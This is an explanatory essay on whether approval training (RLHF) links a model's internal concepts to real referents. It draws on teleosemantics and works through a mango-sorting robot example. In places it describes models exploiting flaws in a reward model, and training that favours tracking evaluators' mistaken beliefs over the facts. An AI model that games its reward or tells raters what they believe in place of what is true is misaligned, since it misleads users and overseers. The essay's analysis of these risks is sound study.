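# Whether training on human approval links a model's concepts to the things they stand for

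## What it means for a concept to refer, and how training on approval works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. People compare pairs of outputs, and developers adjust the system to produce more of the kind that people prefer. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. It is the usual form of approval training, which is any method that moves a model towards outputs that people rate highly.

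Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether approval training links a model's internal states to real things. Some argue that it does, because a person's approval depends partly on how the world is. Others argue that a rating depends on what the person believes, and that people hold false beliefs, are misled by appearances, and use some words that may refer to nothing. The answer depends on what it is for a concept to refer and on what happens during training.

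### Concepts and what they stand for

A concept, as used here, is an internal state that a person or model uses to sort things and reason about them. Its referent is the thing or property in the world that it stands for. An ontology is the whole set of kinds and properties into which a person or model divides the world. A greengrocer's ontology includes ripe and unripe fruit, a chemist's includes sugar concentrations, and neither has to include the other's categories.

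Suppose a company trains a robot to sort fruit. An evaluator, the person whose ratings supply the training signal, approves the robot's work when she judges that the fruit in the "ripe" bin is ripe. In this example, a mango is ripe if its sugar content is above some threshold, whatever it looks like. This definition avoids a difficulty with many real words, such as "happy" or "fair", where it is unclear what in the world, if anything, corresponds to the quantity a person has in mind. Researchers call this the pointers problem. The evaluator may taste the fruit, or she may only look at its colour, which usually goes with sugar content. After enough training, the robot has some internal state that switches on for the fruit it puts in the ripe bin. That state might stand for sugar, for redness, for whatever pleases the evaluator, or for nothing.

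A word that refers to something can be used to make a mistake about it. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2024) illustrates this with a contrast adapted from Hilary Putnam. Ants happen to trace a pattern in the sand that looks like an English sentence saying that Peano proved arithmetic incomplete, and a student named Luke texts the same sentence. Luke is wrong, because Gödel proved it. He can be wrong about Peano only because his word refers to Peano, whereas the ants' pattern isn't wrong about anyone. The same test applies when the robot puts a red, sour mango in the ripe bin. The robot has made an error if its state stands for sugar, but if the state stands for redness, it has identified the mango correctly, even though nobody wanted it to pick out red mangoes.

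The classic statement of the problem is Harnad's *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), which asks readers to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words only in other Chinese words. This is difficult even for someone who already speaks another language. Cryptologists manage something like it with ancient languages, which Harnad attributed to their having a first language and experience of the real world. A learner with no language and nothing but the dictionary would go from one string of characters to another without ever reaching what the strings are about. Harnad thought this version of the task was impossible, and a fair picture of any program that handles symbols purely by their shape. A user can read meaning into the program's output, but that meaning is "parasitic" on meanings in the user's head, as it is with a printed book. The symbol grounding problem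 is how the meaning could belong to the system itself.

His own proposal was to connect words to the world through the senses. A system that has learned to pick out horses and stripes from its sensory input can attach a name to each. It can then define "zebra" as a horse with stripes, and the new word inherits its connection to the world from the two old ones. Someone who knew this definition could recognise a zebra without ever having seen one before.

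Language models raise a similar problem. They compute over vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and a model trained only on text has learned which words tend to occur together. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue that replacing symbols with numbers offers no obvious way to connect them to the world. They distinguish five things researchers have meant by "grounding" and treat referential grounding as fundamental. This is the connection between an internal state and the thing it refers to, and it has to hold without an outside interpreter's help if the meaning is to be the system's own. The word "Paris" refers to the city, and arguably so does a map of Paris. They also reject Harnad's solution because tying a word to a sensory image only ties one representation to another, leaving the image's own link to the world unexplained.

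Harnad held that the link from object to image is simply causal and saw no further problem in it, but the fruit robot suggests that there is one. Sugar, colour and the evaluator's approval may all lie on causal paths that connect with the robot's state, and causal connection alone does not determine which of them the state is about. Teleosemantics is an attempt to choose among them. It holds that a state represents whatever evolution or learning selected it to carry information about. This makes approval training relevant, because training is a form of selection.

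### From comparisons to a changed model

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard recipe. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict the next word across a very large body of text, and they train it on example dialogues to answer questions instead of merely continuing them. The model then produces two or more answers to the same prompt, and evaluators say which they prefer. The developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those preferences so that it can score any new output. They then use reinforcement learning to change the first model so that its outputs score higher. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early and influential case, used roughly 10,000 examples for the initial dialogue training, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

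Evaluators make comparisons because most people find it easier to say which of two things is better than to score either one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) established the modern form of the method on simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and marked one as better, both as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. A typical judgment took three to five seconds, and each task took between half an hour and five hours of human time. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and the reward model supplied the feedback for the rest.

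To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. If the reward model gives outputs *i* and *j* the scores $r_i$ and $r_j$, then the predicted probability that an evaluator prefers *i* is

$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{r_i}}{e^{r_i}+e^{r_j}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}}$$

Suppose the robot has filled two trays with mangoes, and the reward model scores tray A at 2 and tray B at 1. The difference is 1, so the predicted probability that the evaluator prefers A is 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, since only the difference counts. The penalty for the prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the evaluator's actual choice. This is about 0.31 if she picks A and 1.31 if she picks B. Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to reduce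 these penalties over the whole set of comparisons. If evaluators prefer A in about 73 of every 100 comparisons, a difference of 1 is already right, and fitting leaves the scores unchanged.

So a score gap of 1 records how often people choose one tray over another, not how much riper that tray is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device", and adds that the formula does not imply that human values really are single numbers.

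The formula treats disagreement with the scores as noise. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which would lower the 0.73 above to about 0.71. This accounts for slips of attention, which favor either option equally often, but not for an evaluator who errs in the same direction every time. Someone who always assumes red mangoes are ripe makes the same choices as someone who simply prefers red mangoes, so the fitting procedure cannot distinguish them.

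Once the reward model is ready, the developers give the main model fresh prompts, score its outputs, and shift its parameters to make high-scoring outputs more probable. The quantity they maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for output *y* to prompt *x*, and the first term is its average over the model's outputs. The second term measures how far the model's output probabilities $\pi$ have moved from those of the starting model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and the number β sets how strongly that movement is penalised. Developers include the penalty because the score only approximates what people want, and a model trained to maximise the score without this penalty ends up exploiting its flaws. Approval training therefore works on a model that already has a rich set of internal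 states from its earlier training on text, and the penalty keeps the model's behaviour close to where it began.

Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of the later stages of training, alongside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which reinforces results that a procedure can check, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. When a program does the checking, no evaluator's opinion of the particular answer affects the reward. Approval is therefore one of several influences on the concepts of a current commercial model.

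### What the evaluator rates

In the set-up of Christiano and colleagues, each training record consists of two clips and a person's choice between them. The record doesn't separately include what was actually the case, so the facts affect the training update only through that person's judgment.

If two trays of mangoes look alike but one is much sweeter, an evaluator who only looks has no reason to favour either. Her comparison therefore gives the reward model no information about sugar, even though sugar is what makes fruit ripe. If she tastes the mangoes, their sugar affects her choice, which affects the reward model and, through it, the robot. If somebody dyed green mangoes red and the evaluator only looked, the robot would get the same update as for ripe ones.

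In one of the 2017 experiments, the researchers replaced the contractors, for comparison, with a program that always preferred whichever clip had earned more reward in the underlying task. The program's choices depended directly on the true score, while the contractors had to judge from a second or two of video. Yet on some tasks, systems that learned from people outperformed systems that learned from the true reward itself, and the researchers suggested that people's judgments may have given more useful guidance along the way. In training on human approval, facts reach the model only through someone's judgment, and whether that does harm depends on the judgment.

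It also matters what the evaluator rates. A chatbot's evaluator usually rates a text. If the model writes that the mangoes in crate four are ripe, she has the sentence in front of her, but the crate may be in another country. In the standard arrangement, an episode is one prompt and one reply, and she can score the reply without anything further happening in the world. The fruit robot's evaluator rates a result, the fruit in a bin. She can test the fruit for sugar, but if she only glances at the bin through a window, she is judging it by appearance. An evaluator of texts who walks over to crate four and bites into a mango has better evidence of ripeness. The contractors of 2017 fall in between, since they judged behaviour but saw only a short film of it.

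### Three questions that come apart

Arguments about whether approval training "grounds" a model often run together three questions:

- Does some state inside the model refer to anything outside language?
- Does that state refer to the same thing as the human's word?
- Does that state govern what the model says and does?

A robot whose "ripe" state stands for redness refers to something outside language, since redness is a property of mangoes and not of sentences. But that state does not mean what the evaluator means by "ripe". In a later blog post on their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that the contents of a language model's states may likewise match human concepts badly or not at all, because its training history and conditions of success are so unlike ours. People can have a milder form of this mismatch when they connect the same word to the world in different ways, and they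 have to sort out the difference in conversation.

A speaker can also refer to things she cannot identify. Mandelkern and Linzen recall another of Putnam's examples, in which a speaker cannot tell an elm from a beech. When she points at an elm and calls it a beech, she says something false, so her word "beech" must already refer to beeches. A model's mistakes in sorting therefore do not prove that its words fail to refer. But a model whose words refer may still be unable to sort things correctly.

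Suppose the robot has one state that tracks sugar, perhaps through smell and firmness, and another that tracks how the fruit will look to the evaluator, and the second state moves the gripper. The first state refers to ripeness, just as the evaluator's word does, but the robot's owner still receives crates of red, sour mangoes. Showing that sugar level can be read off the robot's internal states doesn't establish which state moves the gripper. To find that out, a researcher can alter the sugar-tracking state from outside and watch whether the sorting changes. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a good theory of content for neural networks should, among other things, let us predict the results of such interventions.

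## The argument that approval gives internal states the job of tracking the world

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière make the most developed case that approval training can connect a model's internal states to real things. They posted the paper in April 2023, revised it in June 2025 and published it in a journal in February 2026. They argue that some of a model's states carry information about the world because people who live in the world wrote the text it learns from. When developers then reward true answers, on their account, training keeps some of those states because of the information they carry, and so gives them the job of carrying it. They do not claim that this gives the model understanding or a mind, because they think a state can be about edges or uranium without either.

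### Five things people call grounding

Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish four kinds of grounding besides referential grounding. Sensorimotor grounding ties a word to sensory and motor states in the same system. For example, "football" might be tied to the sight of a pitch and the movement of kicking. Relational grounding ties words to other words, as when someone learns that bachelors are unmarried men. Communicative grounding is what two speakers do to make sure they have understood each other, such as asking to hear a garbled sentence again. Engineers also speak of grounding when a program consults a store of facts, which is epistemic grounding. MYCIN, an early program for diagnosing blood infections, did this with a database of medical rules.

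All four kinds of grounding connect one representation to another. A rule about bacteria in MYCIN's database needs its own connection to bacteria, and two speakers can settle on a shared meaning for "football" only if their words already mean something. Relational grounding also faces the problem that many different networks of words could be equally coherent, and the links inside a network don't determine whether it describes our world. Coelho Mollo and Millière make an exception for words like "and" and "or", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences they allow, but this exception doesn't cover words like "mango". In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, Cojocariu (2026) thinks the vector grounding problem remains unsolved but agrees that referential grounding is the only kind relevant to it.

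### Information, and the job of carrying it

An explanation of how a state comes to be about something is circular if it relies on other states that are already about things. Philosophers have therefore looked for natural relations that don't involve meaning, and Coelho Mollo and Millière require two such relations.

One is a causal-informational relation. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, and certain cells in the visual cortex carry information about edges because edges usually make them fire. But every effect carries some information about its cause, and smoke over an uninhabited island carries information about fire without representing anything. For a state to represent something, the system also has to use the information. Even that doesn't explain how a state could be mistaken. If the fruit robot's "ripe" state switches on for ripe mangoes and also for red,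 sour ones, it carries information about a mixed class, fruit that is ripe or red. A theory based on information alone gives no reason to count the response to the sour ones as an error.

Information also runs in both directions. Suppose the robot handles 100 mangoes, 50 of them ripe, and its state *S* switches on for 45 of the ripe ones and 5 of the unripe ones. The standard measure of how much *S* reveals about ripeness *R* is their mutual information:

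$$I(S;R)=\sum_{s,r} p(s,r)\,\log_2\frac{p(s,r)}{p(s)\,p(r)}\approx 0.53 \text{ bits}$$

A perfect match would give 1 bit. Swapping *S* and *R* doesn't change the result, so the fruit carries exactly as much information about the robot's state as the state carries about the fruit, yet we wouldn't say that a mango represents the robot's internal state.

The AI alignment researcher Abram Demski, in *Teleosemantics!* (2023), uses this symmetry to ask why a map is about a territory and not the reverse. He answers that someone has optimised the map to fit the territory. A surveyor who finds a river in the wrong place on her map could in principle improve the match by moving the river, but she redraws the map. Training likewise adjusts the robot's state to fit the fruit without changing the fruit.

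Teleosemantics also allows a person's beliefs about something to be entirely wrong. Demski gives the example of a blindfolded person who believes she is in London when she is in Paris. She may have a detailed mental map of her surroundings that is wrong in every respect. Demski doubts that a theory on which a map is about whatever it fits best can explain this case. On a teleosemantic account, her beliefs are about the streets around her because she formed them to reflect those streets.

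Coelho Mollo and Millière's other condition, a history of selection, has the same purpose. They take it from the selected-effects theory of biological function. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. Animals still have hearts because past hearts helped animals survive and reproduce by pumping blood. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and the noise is a by-product. Selection can work over generations or within one life through learning.

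Evolution kept the edge-detecting cells because they responded to edges. In the Kanizsa illusion, people see the outline of a triangle that isn't drawn, and the cells fire even though there is no edge. The cells have failed at their job and misrepresented the scene. Similarly, if an evaluator tastes the robot's mangoes and approves the sweet ones, training strengthens an internal state because it responds to sugar. If that state later switches on for a sour mango, the robot has made a mistake, even if the mango is red.

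### What a model inherits from text

A model that has learned only from text has had no contact with mangoes. Bender and Koller raised this kind of worry in 2020 with a story about a superintelligent octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two castaways. The octopus learns the statistical patterns in their messages, cuts the cable and replies to each castaway in the other's place. It does not know what their signals stand for, and its replies about coconuts seem to mean something only to the castaways.

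Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that patterns in language depend partly on what people use language to describe. People tend to recount events in the order they happened, as in "veni, vidi, vici", and to put words for closely related things near each other. Text reflects the world because its writers perceive things and act on them. A model's state for mangoes can therefore carry information about mangoes through the people who grew, ate and described them.

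Most people's connection to enriched uranium is just as indirect. They have never been near any and learned about it from teachers, writers or journalists, who may also have learned about it from others. Their words still refer to enriched uranium. Concepts such as "democracy" and "university" also spread more through social learning than through contact with documents or buildings. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard a language model as one more link in this chain of testimony.

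Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that the grounding problem concerns whether a system's states have meaning without an interpreter, not how they acquired it. This is their reply to the objection that such reliance on people is what made the model's meanings parasitic in the first place. A student who first hears of uranium from her teacher depends on him for what her word refers to, but it still refers to uranium after he leaves.

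The comparison is imperfect, because someone who has never been near uranium has still handled rocks and metal, whereas a text-trained model has only secondhand information. Harnad's learner could build the concept "zebra" from her own experience of horses and stripes, but the model has to rely on other people's experience. In a 2026 blog post, Coelho Mollo and Millière granted that this complete dependence on human mediation is a substantial difference from the biological case, though they didn't think it broke the connection between the model's concepts and the things they stand for.

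### From true answers to states that track the facts

Coelho Mollo and Millière admit that finding information about the world inside a model is the easiest part of the task. It is much harder to show that any state has the function of carrying that information. Training certainly selects for something, but that might be success at a task unrelated to real things such as mangoes. The difficulty, for which they cite Butlin's *Sharing Our Concepts with Machines* (2021), is whether a model's history relates it to the right sorts of things, namely objects and properties in the world.

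They deal with it by distinguishing a model's proximate function from its ultimate functions. The proximate function of a language model is to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. If a web page wrongly gives Sydney as the capital of Australia, a model that predicts "Sydney" there has done this job perfectly, because its prediction is judged only against the text. An ultimate function is a broader task the model accomplishes by producing tokens, such as describing something correctly, and success at that task can depend on things outside language. Similarly, the robot's gripper closes on a mango, and by closing on the right ones it fills the bin with ripe fruit.

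Coelho Mollo and Millière originally found the source of such an ultimate function in RLHF. Some of the prompts are questions with only one true answer, and workers rank the model's replies by explicit norms, which typically include honesty or truthfulness. From there the argument runs as follows:

1. Developers tell evaluators to prefer truthful answers.
2. Whether an answer is truthful depends on how things are outside language.
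3. So the answers that training reinforces depend partly on the facts.
4. Some internal states help the model to produce true answers, and they do so by carrying information about the facts.
5. Training therefore keeps those states because they carry that information.
6. A state that a learning process keeps because it carries information about something has the function of carrying it.
7. So those states represent the facts in question, and they misrepresent them when they get them wrong.

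Coelho Mollo and Millière call the resulting function world-involving, because success at it depends on how things are outside language. Anyone who rejects teleosemantics will reject the move from "kept because it carries information" to "has the function of carrying it". The rest of the argument is about training. Approval training strengthens whichever of a model's existing states lead to approved answers, but the argument covers only states that helped by carrying information about the subject of the question. If the true answers in some set of comparisons also happen to be the longer ones, training will strengthen states that lengthen answers. Those states don't gain the function of tracking facts, since they would have lengthened the answers whatever the facts were.

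The 2025 version has a toy example that removes such complications. Judges compare answers solely by which one contains more truth and fewer falsehoods. Developers then apply direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that skips the reward model and makes preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less so. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that this process selects internal states for how well they track the relevant facts. The example assumes that preferences follow the facts, but real evaluators can prefer only what they believe to be true, so critics argue that training selects for agreement with evaluators' beliefs.

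Demski separates two aims a speaker might have. She may choose her words to represent her information accurately, or to produce a certain belief in her audience. In the second case, she is lying if that belief differs from her own. Demski also considers the worry that an agent that chooses every action for its consequences would seem never to choose words for their accuracy, so its words would have no meaning in the teleosemantic sense. He doesn't accept this, because an agent can adopt accuracy as a robust subgoal in particular circumstances. He thinks people often do, though he would like a more detailed picture of how this works. If approval training gives a model the aim of accuracy, its answers are about mangoes in the way the argument needs.

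### Frequent errors and unlikely twins

Approval-trained models still make things up, but Coelho Mollo and Millière don't regard this as an objection, because a state can have a function and often fail at it. Fleeing from a harmless rustle does a prey animal little harm, while ignoring a real predator may kill it, so evolution can favour a detector that gives mostly false alarms. Each false alarm still represents a predator as present when there isn't one. Likewise, a model that invents a court case has said something false about the courts, provided that training gave the relevant states the function of tracking such things.

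This reply protects the argument but reduces its practical interest. If accuracy doesn't affect whether a state refers, then showing that a model's states refer gives users no assurance that its answers are right. Coelho Mollo and Millière also restrict the conclusion, in a footnote, to domains in which training emphasised factual accuracy. If developers rewarded a model for correct answers about medicine and charming ones about poetry, it might have world-involving functions only for medicine.

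Grindrod objected in 2024 that fine-tuning, the further training that follows a model's initial training on text, is too marginal to determine whether a model has meaning, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that how impressive a system is doesn't determine whether it has meaning. Some very simple organisms have states that represent things, while a complex system might produce remarkable outputs without such states. A small amount of training could add little to a model's abilities and still introduce a standard of correctness that the model previously lacked.

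The standard may also be too easy to meet. Commenting on the 2026 post, Wojciech Kryszak pointed out that engineers also tune the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller to guide successful behaviour, and he asked what the difference was. Coelho Mollo and Millière already hold that cells in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding them, so a very simple device whose states have content would not refute them, though it would make the conclusion about language models less interesting.

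Suppose someone fills an untrained model with random numbers that happen to match the parameters of a fully trained model exactly. The two models give identical answers to every question, but Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only the trained one has states that refer, because the other has no past in which its states acquired a function. Even brief training would begin to supply one. Philosophers have long argued over the same case with a human duplicate formed by lightning in a swamp, and those who find the verdict absurd have a reason to doubt the whole theory. The theory also implies that researchers could not determine whether a real model's states refer by inspecting its parameters or behaviour alone, since the same parameters with a different history would have different contents or none.

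### Cameras and robot bodies

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that a model can link its concepts to the world without a camera or a body, although many people assume it needs one. They think a model trained on text and then rewarded for accuracy can meet both of their conditions for this link, and that a camera or a body isn't enough to meet them.

The 2023 version supports this with a thought experiment in which implants record everything millions of people see, hear and do over their lives. Developers then train a network to predict the next few seconds of a recording from the seconds before. The network's states for words would be richly connected to sights, sounds and movements. But it would still have only recordings that people produced through their dealings with the world, just as a language model has only their text.

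CLIP is trained on pairs of images and captions to give an image and its own caption similar vectors, and mismatched pairs dissimilar ones. It meets the causal condition, since people took the photographs and described what was in them. But Coelho Mollo and Millière see no standard of success in its training beyond the matching itself. In 2023 they concluded that such models fail to achieve referential grounding, and by 2025 they called it doubtful that CLIP could achieve it. The later, softer verdict is easier to defend, because they allow that predicting text can sometimes select for states that track the world, and so can hardly rule out that matching captions does too.

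SayCan joins a language model to a robot. Given the request "bring me an apple", the model writes out steps such as finding the apple and picking it up, and separate machinery carries them out. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so connecting it to a robot doesn't change what its states are about. Coelho Mollo and Millière also note that the steps are goals, which succeed when the world changes to fit them, rather than statements, which succeed if they fit the world. Changing the world to fit a goal is, in Demski's terms, the surveyor moving the river.

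A body does matter when training depends on what the body does. Coelho Mollo and Millière give Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series as recent examples. Developers train these systems on images, language, the position of the robot's body and records of its actions. The training keeps some internal states because they help the system choose actions that work. The same would be true of the fruit robot if its training depended on the sweetness of the mangoes it picked.

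### From one training method to alien contents

In 2023, Coelho Mollo and Millière called the function that RLHF supplies "the missing ingredient for referential grounding". They described it mainly as a function of the model, which is to produce correct statements. More cautiously, they suggested that examples in a prompt could set a temporary standard of truth for a model without changing its parameters.

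The 2025 version assigns the function to the internal states that help the model answer correctly. This is an improvement, because a system could have the function of producing true sentences without any particular state in it standing for mangoes. The argument also draws on more kinds of training. RLHF is now one of several methods of preference tuning, and Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that helpfulness and harmlessness involve the world as much as accuracy does. Advice on storing mangoes helps only if the mangoes keep, and it does harm only through its effects. They add that training on examples of instructions and good responses might be enough, because following an instruction often requires getting the facts right. Accuracy remains their clearest case, because an evaluator who reads the advice usually never learns what happened to the mangoes.

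In the same revision, Coelho Mollo and Millière expand a tentative suggestion into a second argument. They had suggested that text prediction alone might give states world-involving functions in limited domains, and they now develop this idea by drawing on models trained to play board games. In the abstract of the published version, they no longer name any training method and require only a history of selection that gives states the function of carrying information. Approval was the main source of the connection and is now one of several, although in their 2026 post they still describe the argument from fine-tuning as their most straightforward one.

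In that post they also suggest that the theory may need replacing, because philosophers developed it for biological systems and the best account of content for artificial networks could be substantially different. They suspect that the contents of a model's states fail to match human concepts, either partly or completely, and they call such contents "alien". Even though it learned from human text, a model might track features that matter for prediction, reward or control without using the categories people use.

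This is in tension with the uranium example, in which a chain of testimony gives the model's state the same referent as the human word. If selection fixes what a state is about, and the selection pressures on a model differ from those on people, then a model that shares our words may not share our referents. A footnote in the 2025 version sets aside the traditional worry about which content a state has, because Coelho Mollo and Millière treat theories of content as scientific explanations and think the worry is misguided when it is purely metaphysical. For the owner of the fruit robot, though, the worry is practical. Training could select a state because it tracks some mixture of sugar, firmness and smell that neither the greengrocer nor the chemist has a word for. That state would be about the fruit, but it might match "ripe" on every mango the evaluator had tasted and differ on the next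 crate.

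## The objection that approval selects for what evaluators believe

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper in the programme of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), accepts Coelho Mollo and Millière's theory of representation but rejects what they conclude from it about approval. It applies the teleosemantic test and concludes that a model trained only to predict text represents just how words occur together. It argues that fine-tuning then redirects the model's representations towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their ratings. On this view, an approval-trained model represents what people believe about mangoes rather than the mangoes themselves.

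One can reconstruct how the theory leads to this conclusion. Facts affect what training rewards only through an evaluator's judgment. If she believes something false, a false answer that agrees with her gets the same reward that a true one would have if she had known better. If she has never heard of some fact, an answer that states it gets no extra reward for being true. Training therefore reinforces only answers that an evaluator believed. Most of them may also be true, but not all. If a state represents whatever training kept it for carrying information about, then these states represent evaluators' beliefs.

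This claim is about what a model's states refer to. It doesn't imply that they refer to nothing, because a belief is outside language just as a mango is. The paper adds that a system can be competent about the world without having states directed at the world, at least when that competence is understanding. A model that tracked the beliefs of experienced fruit growers would give good advice about mangoes and would be wrong only where the growers were. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, reaches a similar view by treating language models as philosophers of science treat scientific models. He argues that language models represent a class of appropriate text that their makers construct, and do not directly represent the world.

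### The frog and the pellet

Whether approval selects for facts or for evaluators' beliefs is a version of an older problem for teleosemantics. When a small dark thing moves across a frog's field of view, cells in its eye fire and its tongue shoots out. The frog usually catches a fly, but it will also snap at a BB pellet, a small metal ball, and philosophers disagree about whether this is a mistake. If evolution selected the detector for finding flies, snapping at the pellet is a mistake. If evolution selected it for finding food, the pellet is still a mistake, but a nutritious beetle would not be. If the detector is for finding small dark moving things, the frog detected the pellet correctly, even though it got no food.

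In the ponds where frogs evolved, these descriptions applied to nearly the same objects, so the frogs that caught small dark moving things also caught flies and ate. Which frogs survived therefore doesn't settle what the detector is for. Philosophers call this the problem of indeterminate content. It threatens the main attraction of teleosemantics, which is that it explains how a state can be wrong.

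Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Nicholas Shea have each proposed an answer. *The dilemma of ahistorical teleosemantics* counts all three among the large majority of teleosemanticists who derive functions from history, but they look at different parts of that history.

Millikan works out what a signal means by looking at whatever uses it. David Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* explains her idea with monkeys that run up trees when they hear a leopard alarm and look up when they hear an eagle alarm. The calling monkey produces the signal, and the responding monkey consumes it. The call is true in the circumstances where the response would help the listener survive, so the first call is about leopards and the second about eagles. Inside the frog, the consumer is the machinery that strikes and swallows. Swallowing helps the frog only if the object is food, so the signal is mistaken when a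 pellet triggers it.

Neander argues that the function of the frog's detecting cells is to respond to small, dark, moving things, because responding to them got frogs fed. On her account, firing at a pellet is not an error, at least for the cells. It would be an error for them to fire at something large and pale.

Shea asks which facts explain why the behaviour persisted. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes how he applies this to the frog. Snapping at little black flying things became a stable habit only because those things tended to be flies, or nutritious objects. The explanation therefore includes their being flies or nutritious, but not their being little and black. On this account, the frog makes a mistake when it snaps at a pellet, but it is still unsettled whether the frog represents "fly" or "nutritious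 object".

### Ripe, or ripe in the evaluator's opinion

The fruit robot's "ripe" state may be about sugar, colour, or what the evaluator will call ripe. As long as she is right about every mango, the robot's training history contains no ripe mango that she judged unripe, just as the frog's history contained few pellets.

On Millikan's theory, the answer depends on what counts as success for the gripper, which uses the state. A gripper doesn't survive or reproduce, and the nearest equivalent is the approval that made training preserve its behaviour. This suggests that the state is correct whenever the evaluator would approve of the result. The answer may be different for a chatbot if, as with the monkeys, the producer and the consumer are separate. If the chatbot writes that crate four is ripe, the consumer may be a customer who buys the crate, and buying it is a good idea only if the mangoes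 are ripe. But a history of such purchases can give the chatbot's states a function only if the customers' satisfaction affects its training. In the standard arrangement, the episode ends with the rating, before anyone buys anything.

Neander's theory supports the critics less. The evaluator's judgment comes after the robot has sorted the fruit, so the state that did the sorting can't be caused by that judgment or have the function of responding to it. Her account therefore implies that the state represents a property of the fruit, though this may be colour or smell rather than sugar, since the robot's sensors pick up colour and smell. A chatbot is a harder case because its inputs are words, which suggests that its states are about words, and a prompt can also reveal its writer's beliefs. Neander developed the account for sensory states, and it is unclear how far it extends to a system that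 has only text.

On Shea's theory, the evaluator's method matters most. If she tastes the mangoes, their sugar explains why she approved some and not others, and therefore why the robot's habits persisted. If she only looks at them, their colour explains this, and sugar is just a property that usually accompanied the one that mattered, like being little and black in the frog's case. So two robots with identical hardware could have states about different things because their evaluators judged the fruit differently, one by taste and the other by sight.

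### A ripe mango that the evaluator rejects

Some mangoes stay green when they ripen. Suppose the robot smells the sugar in one of these and puts it in the ripe bin, but an evaluator who judges by colour marks this as a failure. If the robot's state is about sugar, the robot was right and the evaluator was wrong, but if the state is about what she will call ripe, the robot was wrong about her judgement. The robot's behaviour and the penalty are the same on both readings, so only the history of the state can determine which one is correct.

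*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* gives a similar case about text, in which Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and few people hear of it for a while. A model that still answers "Warsaw" is wrong if its task is to name capitals, but right if its task is to predict the most likely next word, because people are still writing "Warsaw". Adding an evaluator who has missed the news extends the case to approval. A model that answers "Kraków" then loses approval for a true answer. The state behind that answer has succeeded if earlier training selected it for tracking capitals, and failed if earlier training selected it for tracking what evaluators believe about them.

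The paper argues that text prediction never penalises a false sentence for being false, whereas RLHF tends to select against semantically inappropriate answers, including false ones, "in virtue of their semantic inappropriateness". *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* agrees about text prediction but disagrees about RLHF, although both papers base their conclusions on the history of training. They disagree over whether an answer gets a low rating because it is false or only because the evaluator believes it is false.

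The 2025 paper suggests testing this by adjusting a model's internal geometry so that it corresponds more closely either to real pairings of countries and capitals or to common pairings of words, such as Australia with Sydney. If the first adjustment improves performance more, the model probably relies on its correspondence to the real capitals. But the researcher has to decide beforehand what counts as better performance, and the paper accepts that different criteria could lead to different results. A researcher who measures true answers and one who measures approved answers could run the same experiment and reach opposite conclusions about what the model's states are for.

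### Whether the evaluator's knowledge can fix the function

Defenders of the truth reading can reply that a thing's function comes from its successes. Hearts are for pumping blood, however many of them fail. Similarly, the cases in which the evaluator knew the answer might determine what the robot's state is for, and the cases in which she was fooled would be accidents.

This reply is harder to make for approval training than for the frog. As Cojocariu points out, a frog that snaps at pellets goes hungry, so catching pellets never helped preserve the detector. In approval training, however, a false answer that the evaluator believes earns full reward. It strengthens the states that produced it just as a true answer would, so it is part of the history that explains why those states exist. Anyone who wants to exclude such answers from that history needs a reason that doesn't assume truth was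 the goal.

How much this matters depends on whether the model can predict the evaluator's mistakes. Suppose she sees 100 ripe mangoes and 100 unripe ones, and would approve of putting 90 of the ripe and 20 of the unripe in the ripe bin. A robot that puts only the 100 ripe mangoes in that bin gets her approval for 90 of them, while a robot that puts in exactly the mangoes she calls ripe gets her approval for all 110. If the 10 ripe mangoes she rejects are all green and the 20 unripe ones she accepts are all red, the robot can learn to predict her mistakes from colour, and training will favour a state that tracks her opinion over one that tracks sugar.

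If her mistakes come from passing distraction, nothing about a mango warns the robot of them. In symbols, with *A* for approval, *R* for whether the mango is ripe and *x* for anything else the robot can detect,

$$P(A \mid R, x) = P(A \mid R)$$

The robot then can't do better than to sort by ripeness. Training doesn't favor a separate state for her opinion, because that state would switch on for the same mangoes as a state for sugar. So the objection is strongest where evaluators share a mistaken belief or a misleading rule of thumb, and weaker where they are just careless, since training then still selects for ripeness.

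Approval often depends on truth, and the dependence is close when evaluators can check a claim directly, as by tasting a fruit. This only partly answers the objection, because the dependence varies by subject within a single model's training. Evaluators may know the capital of France but hold confident false beliefs about nutrition. The same round of training could then give a model some states whose function is to track facts and others whose function is to track a popular error.

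### One step further from the mangoes

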